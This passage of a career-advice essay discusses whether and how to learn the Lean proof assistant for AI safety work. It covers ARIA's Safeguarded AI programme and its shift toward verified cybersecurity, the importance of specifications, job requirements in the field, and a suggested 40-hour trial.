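Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. ARIA is funding tools that help people audit those specifications and assumptions, for example by generating edge cases and counterexamples. Learners therefore benefit more than before from knowing how to read Lean statements critically, and less from writing long proofs by hand.

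### ARIA changes course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme shows how quickly AI progress can upset a research plan. In 2024 ARIA set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The £59m programme had three strands: mathematical languages and tools, machine learning, and real-world applications. Its leaders hoped a successful demonstration would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

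For the machine learning strand, ARIA planned to give £18m to a single non-profit organisation to develop AI that could build world models and proofs. It invited up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but cancelled the competition in November 2025, close to the deadline. Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded expectations, and that general-purpose models would probably soon have most of the abilities the £18m was meant to buy. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. ARIA moved the money to the tools strand.

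ARIA next called off the second phase of the applications strand. Nine teams had begun work on the strand by April 2025, two of them led by Oxford, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team in the programme, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The second phase was supposed to put such work into practice. According to ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the strand was meant to show that people could get the benefits of AI through a guarded system, at much lower risk than through a general chatbot. This would have mattered most if developers had kept the riskiest models from the public, and ARIA concluded that they would not. The first nine projects could run to their scheduled end.

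Dalrymple ran the programme for almost three years, then handed it over to Ammann in spring 2026 and became a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). ARIA listed Ammann as Programme Director in October 2026. In early December its team list did not include her, but the same page still had the announcement of her appointment and named no successor.

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 confirmed the new direction and gave a second reason for giving up the original plan: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, and would try them first on cybersecurity. ARIA thus moved from the strong claim in the previous section, about safe AI, towards the modest one, about secure components.

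Cybersecurity had also become more urgent. Ammann describes AI models finding a Linux bug that had gone unnoticed since 2003 and a serious 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a carefully audited operating system. Attackers can use the same models, and defenders need time to install each fix. Dalrymple's favourite idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems used to communicate over dedicated wires and now often use the internet.

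ARIA's call for proposals opened in May. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5m to £3.5m for each "blue team", which would build and verify software, and £2m to £3m for a "red team" to attack it. ARIA has since split £22m between eight projects, which will try to find out how far AI can help people verify software and hardware of the quality that industry uses. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and the red team attacks each verified system. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

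### The skills ARIA paid for

ARIA's first grants went mainly to mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. It lists 22 theory projects, with titles such as "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI" and "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic". Many draw on category theory, the abstract mathematics of how structures fit together. Others draw on probability or the theory of programming languages. Neither Lean nor any other proof assistant appears in the titles. Someone who wanted to join this group in 2024 would have done better to learn category theory than Lean.

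Later calls were for people with different skills. ARIA wanted software engineers to turn the theory into a working platform and specialists in human-computer interaction to make it usable. Innovate UK Business Connect put the budget for both at £14.2m. A separate call was for economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how society should govern the results. The applications teams needed to know about energy networks, telecoms or clinical trials.

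The cybersecurity strand is the first in which proof engineering is central. ARIA now accepts further proposals at any time and reviews them every quarter, though it expects to fund only a few. It looks for teams that combine three areas: security and systems engineering, formal methods and proof engineering, and experience of working with AI. Knowing Lean would cover only part of the second area. ARIA's summary of the call requires machine-checked proofs but doesn't name a proof assistant, so Lean is one option among several.

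These shifts were fast compared with the time it takes to train. The call for verified security software came thirteen months after the announcement of the nine applications teams. A student who began a three-year PhD when the programme started in mid-2024, hoping to work on the gatekeeper, would graduate about six months before the programme ends, and ARIA has already dropped the gatekeeper plan. The tools strand continued through both changes and grew, but by May 2026 ARIA had committed all of its money, so newcomers can join that work only through a team that already has funding.

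## Who should learn Lean, how much, and what else do they need?

The best-known career advice on formal verification predates AI that can write proofs. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, rates expertise in the field "Sometimes recommended — under-researched". Its staff interviewed several people with relevant expertise and spent at least half a day reading existing advice. Their review is undated, but much of its wording goes back to June 2020. 80,000 Hours highlights improving proof assistants as potentially very valuable, and suggests entering the field through a degree or, for people with a computer science background, through self-study.

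### An insider's change of direction

Quinn Dougherty examined the same career path in 2021 and was pessimistic about it, although he enjoyed the tools and had written small mathematical libraries in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). He thought there was a two-thirds to three-quarters chance that an expert in verification tools could not help prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. One reason was that nobody could say precisely what safe behaviour means for an arbitrary AI system. He was also most worried about the combined effect of many slightly misaligned systems, which more precise code would do little to prevent.

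One commenter moved from working on machine learning for formal verification to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The commenter thought most altruistic people who would be good at verification would do more good working on alignment directly, though this might change if many more people took up theoretical alignment work.

Dougherty's estimate left out careers in information security, the field he later went into. He wrote a newsletter on guaranteed-safe AI, then refocused it in late 2025 on securing AI with formal methods. The word "guarantee" bothered him because he sees proofs as one of several layers of defence, each imperfect. He also saw more to gain from fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody would do by default. His company, Forall, is a small contractor working between the AI and formal methods communities, starting with evaluations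 and training environments for AI models.

In *AI Security is Harm Reduction*, Dougherty compares this work to giving drug users clean needles. He doesn't approve of companies building AI that improves itself, but he expects them to build it anyway and would like it to be secure. He moved to the more modest goal of securing particular components, which the 2021 estimate didn't cover, so his later career isn't a retraction of that estimate.

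Dougherty has also warned that the venture capital flowing into formal methods, and into Lean especially, will not improve AI security by default. Recent job postings support his warning. *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI* is a job working on a state-of-the-art AI prover, for people who know both AI and a tool such as Lean or Rocq. Jane Street, a trading firm, has a *Formal Methods Engineer* vacancy because it wants to combine formal methods with AI agents in its own programming. Neither is a safety job, though both may be excellent for someone who likes proofs.

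### Why specifications may be the scarcer skill

Once AI can find the proofs, someone still has to decide what to prove, and this can go badly. Galois has long experience doing formal verification for clients, and its *Specifications Don't Exist* describes clients who respond to a request for a specification of a giant system with a two-slide presentation or a 7,000-page requirements document. When Galois finds that the system behaves differently from the document, clients tend to reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. When Galois offers to write a formal specification with them, it has to ask about situations they have never considered.

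Some software, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, is much easier to specify because it has clear boundaries and its users mostly agree on what it should do. The PDF format is hard to specify, even though it has a published standard and many programs that read it. People blame the program when a file won't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files in its own slightly different way. Galois spent several years on a formal specification, working with the body that maintains the standard. The result matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what its authors thought they should do. For most files in a large collection, nobody could say whether they were good or bad.

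Galois expects that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because even Claude can't tell them what they should want software to do.

Small programs have this problem too. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, takes a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, and another may want 1, 3, 4, with both 2s gone. Lahiri also describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Here are that program and the main requirement in Lean:

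```lean
def common (_a _b : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem common_ok (a b : List Nat) (x : Nat) :
    x ∈ common a b → x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b := by
  simp [common]
```

The underscores mark inputs that the function ignores. The theorem states that if `x` is in the result, then `x` is in both lists. The result is always empty, so this is true, and Lean accepts the proof. Replacing `→` with `↔` ("if and only if") would also require every shared element to be in the result, so this useless program would fail.

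Lahiri's team caught the flaw with an automated check that replaced the known answer to an example with a wrong one and tested whether the specification still accepted it. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3, so a specification that also accepts an empty list is too weak. Their checks exposed several other errors that human reviewers had missed, which suggests that specification writers need to check whether the specification accepts wrong answers as well as read it carefully.

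AI will probably take over part of this work. Language models wrote requirements that caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. TiCoder looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs give different results and has the user pick the right one. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%, though the study was small and used benchmark problems. More importantly, TiCoder works only if the user knows the answer, and Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Brooker (2026) adds that requirements often conflict, and leaves people to resolve those conflicts even when agents write all the code.

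Specifying an AI agent is harder still. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes writing specifications for agents as a first step toward making them reliable, with some conditions in ordinary language. A condition like "don't send anything the user would find embarrassing" may be what the user wants, but Lean can't do much with it until someone formally defines "embarrassing".

So the scarce skill is mainly finding out what people need, stating it exactly, and looking for ways to satisfy the statement without meeting the need. Lean's syntax is a smaller part of it. People can practise the last two steps in Lean, but the first takes knowledge of a particular field, such as cryptography or power grids.

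The Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship offered practice in all of this. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programmes, and the nonprofit Atlas Computing scheduled it for June to September 2026, according to *Apply to Mentor Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship by May 5th*. One track covered extracting specifications from documents, old systems and people, and another covered checking that specifications were correct and complete. Fellows could also compare several programs generated from one specification, or attack the verification tools themselves. The organisers required no particular background. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed the commitment as 8 to 30 hours a week over four months, or at least roughly 140 hours in total. The work was remote and unpaid by default.

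A project that Apart Research listed in May 2026, when the organisers held a hackathon on the same topics, gives an idea of what a short project can achieve. The team gave an AI model 50 Dafny tasks and added a second model to comment on its failed attempts. When the second model was no more capable than the first, the final success rate didn't change. The share of tasks solved within two attempts rose from 66% to 72%, a difference of three tasks that could easily be chance. A more capable second model noticed a missing proof step in one task that had failed every time, and the first model then solved it. This is a small but useful clue about how to build such systems.

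Atlas Computing is also working on the tools, with a grant to build an AI tool that generates, reviews and validates specifications (Schmidt Sciences, *Evan Miyazono*).

### What employers ask for

Employers in this area usually want experience with some proof tool, but few insist on Lean. IronVelo, a security company, accepts Lean, Rocq, Verus, Dafny and several others for its *Formal Methods Engineer* vacancy, and prefers people who also know systems engineering or programming languages. Index Ventures lists a job at Harmonic, which makes the AI prover Aristotle, that requires practical experience with at least one proof assistant. The job also involves travelling to customers and explaining the technology to them. Logical Intelligence treats Lean as a bonus, but requires the ability to learn it quickly and to use AI tools thoughtfully.

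Some employers now hire people specifically to direct AI provers. *Blockchain formal verification @ category labs* calls for experience using AI to speed up proofs and specifications. The company's staff still review the most important specifications by hand.

The vacancies closest to guaranteed-safe AI require a mix of skills. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Software Engineer* would work with Tegmark and colleagues for $70,000 to $150,000 a year. The work is mostly on Verus, and the only Lean part is building a tool to export unproved statements from Verus to Lean. The essential criteria for ARIA's *Technical Specialist, AI / Computer Science*, which closed in May 2026, included first-hand expertise in formal methods or programming language theory, and active use of AI tools with an informed view of how they fail. Security experience and category theory were desirable but not essential.

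Senior jobs focus more on getting verified software into use. ARIA advertised for a *Technical and Translational Lead* (2026), at about £105,000, to run the cybersecurity funding call and move its projects towards field trials. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Director, Formal Methods* pays $300,000 to $370,000. The foundation is looking for industrial experience in verification or a related field, and experience running a research programme, a start-up or a large set of grants. Dougherty, who recommended the ARIA job to his readers, also wants to hire someone. His 2026 notes describe a person with a logician's skills who will assemble existing parts and get them to a user.

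These adverts are a small sample, and employers don't always hire the person they describe. Still, someone whose only relevant skill is Lean would be a weak candidate for most of these jobs.

### Four kinds of reader

Security and systems engineers have the best case for learning Lean deeply. They already know how attackers get in, which takes years to learn, and can choose components worth verifying. They could do work like Microsoft's on SymCrypt. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* reports that the Beneficial AI Foundation is also funding a proof of the Signal messaging software in Lean. Engineers who write Rust every day might start with Verus, where the specification is written alongside the code, and move to Lean when a proof needs more mathematics.

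The engineer could spend the same months finding and fixing bugs. Dougherty noted in early 2026 that the company AISLE had found 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, apparently without formal methods. He has also written, half-jokingly, that property-based tests, such as those written with Hypothesis, give 80% of the value of a proof for 20% of the effort. For code that changes every week, these tests are probably the better choice. Proofs make more sense for small, stable components that a lot of other software depends on.

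Mathematicians interested in the theory of world models need Lean mainly to read and check what an AI has produced. Probability and control theory will be more useful to them. One of ARIA's projects is about supermartingale certificates. Such a certificate is, roughly, a danger score for every state of a system. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every forbidden state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching a forbidden state is then at most the starting score. A drone that starts with a score of 0.001 has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever entering a forbidden state, provided the model of the drone is right. Lean can check the argument, but someone has to find a suitable score and justify the model.

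Category theory offers fewer options, because much of the demand for it in this field came from ARIA, which has already committed its money for that work. A mathematician who learns Lean deeply instead may end up in a job like Mistral's. They could also spend the time on alignment theory, as the commenter on Dougherty's review would have advised.

I would advise machine learning researchers not to learn Lean yet, because they have better alternatives. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its fellows programme since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it, on subjects such as interpretability and the oversight of AI systems. Those figures cover only people who were admitted, so they overstate what a typical applicant can expect, but they show that there is an established route into experimental safety research.

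Researchers who want to combine the two fields can do so without becoming proof engineers. MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)* describes a mentored research stream, led by a Google DeepMind scientist, on formally specifying unsafe behaviour by AI agents and on what can't be specified. Forall's training environments also combine them, since a proof checker can score a model's answers automatically. Researchers can learn to read Lean when they start a project like these.

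An undecided student should learn enough Lean to read a theorem and then stop for a while. Programming, probability, basic security and some machine learning are useful on every path described here, while a thesis built around one proof assistant is useful on far fewer. Dafny may be a better first tool for a student who is more interested in programs than in mathematics, because its solver automates much of the proof and leaves more time for the specification. The main drawback of going deep too early is missing a first research project in security or machine learning, where the student would learn more about what they are good at than in another month of proofs.

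### A 40-hour trial

This trial is only a suggestion, and the hours are rough.

1. **Take a free tutorial (15 hours).** The Natural Number Game runs in a browser and teaches proofs as a series of puzzles. After that, programmers can read the first chapters of *Functional Programming in Lean*, and mathematicians can read *Mathematics in Lean*. Both books are free online.
2. **Verify one small program by hand (10 hours).** Write a function that returns the elements two lists share. State what it should do and prove it, without help from AI.
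3. **Do it again with an AI agent (5 hours).** Describe the task in plain English and let the agent write the specification, program and proof. Look for `sorry` and unexpected axioms, then compare the agent's specification with your own.
4. **Look for flaws in both specifications (10 hours).** Try to write a wrong program that satisfies each one. Should the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give one 2 or two? Does the order matter? Ask a friend what they would expect before showing them the theorem. Then try to specify something messier, such as who may open a shared file after its owner leaves the company.

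Struggling with the second step is no reason to give up, since AI can now do most of that work. The fourth step is more informative. It is a good sign if you found a flaw the agent had missed, wanted to repair it, and can name a real component whose failure would be serious enough to justify the same treatment. A security engineer in that position could use ARIA's teaming platform, which Innovate UK Business Connect describes as a way to find collaborators with complementary expertise. A student could apply for a part-time fellowship.

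If you enjoyed getting Lean to accept the proof but found the argument about shared files tedious, you may like formal mathematics more than safety work. If you still can't tell what a short theorem claims without asking an AI, it makes sense to stop learning Lean, or to try Dafny before deciding. It also makes sense for a machine learning researcher to stop if they enjoyed the trial but didn't find a project, because there are plenty of experiments to run instead.
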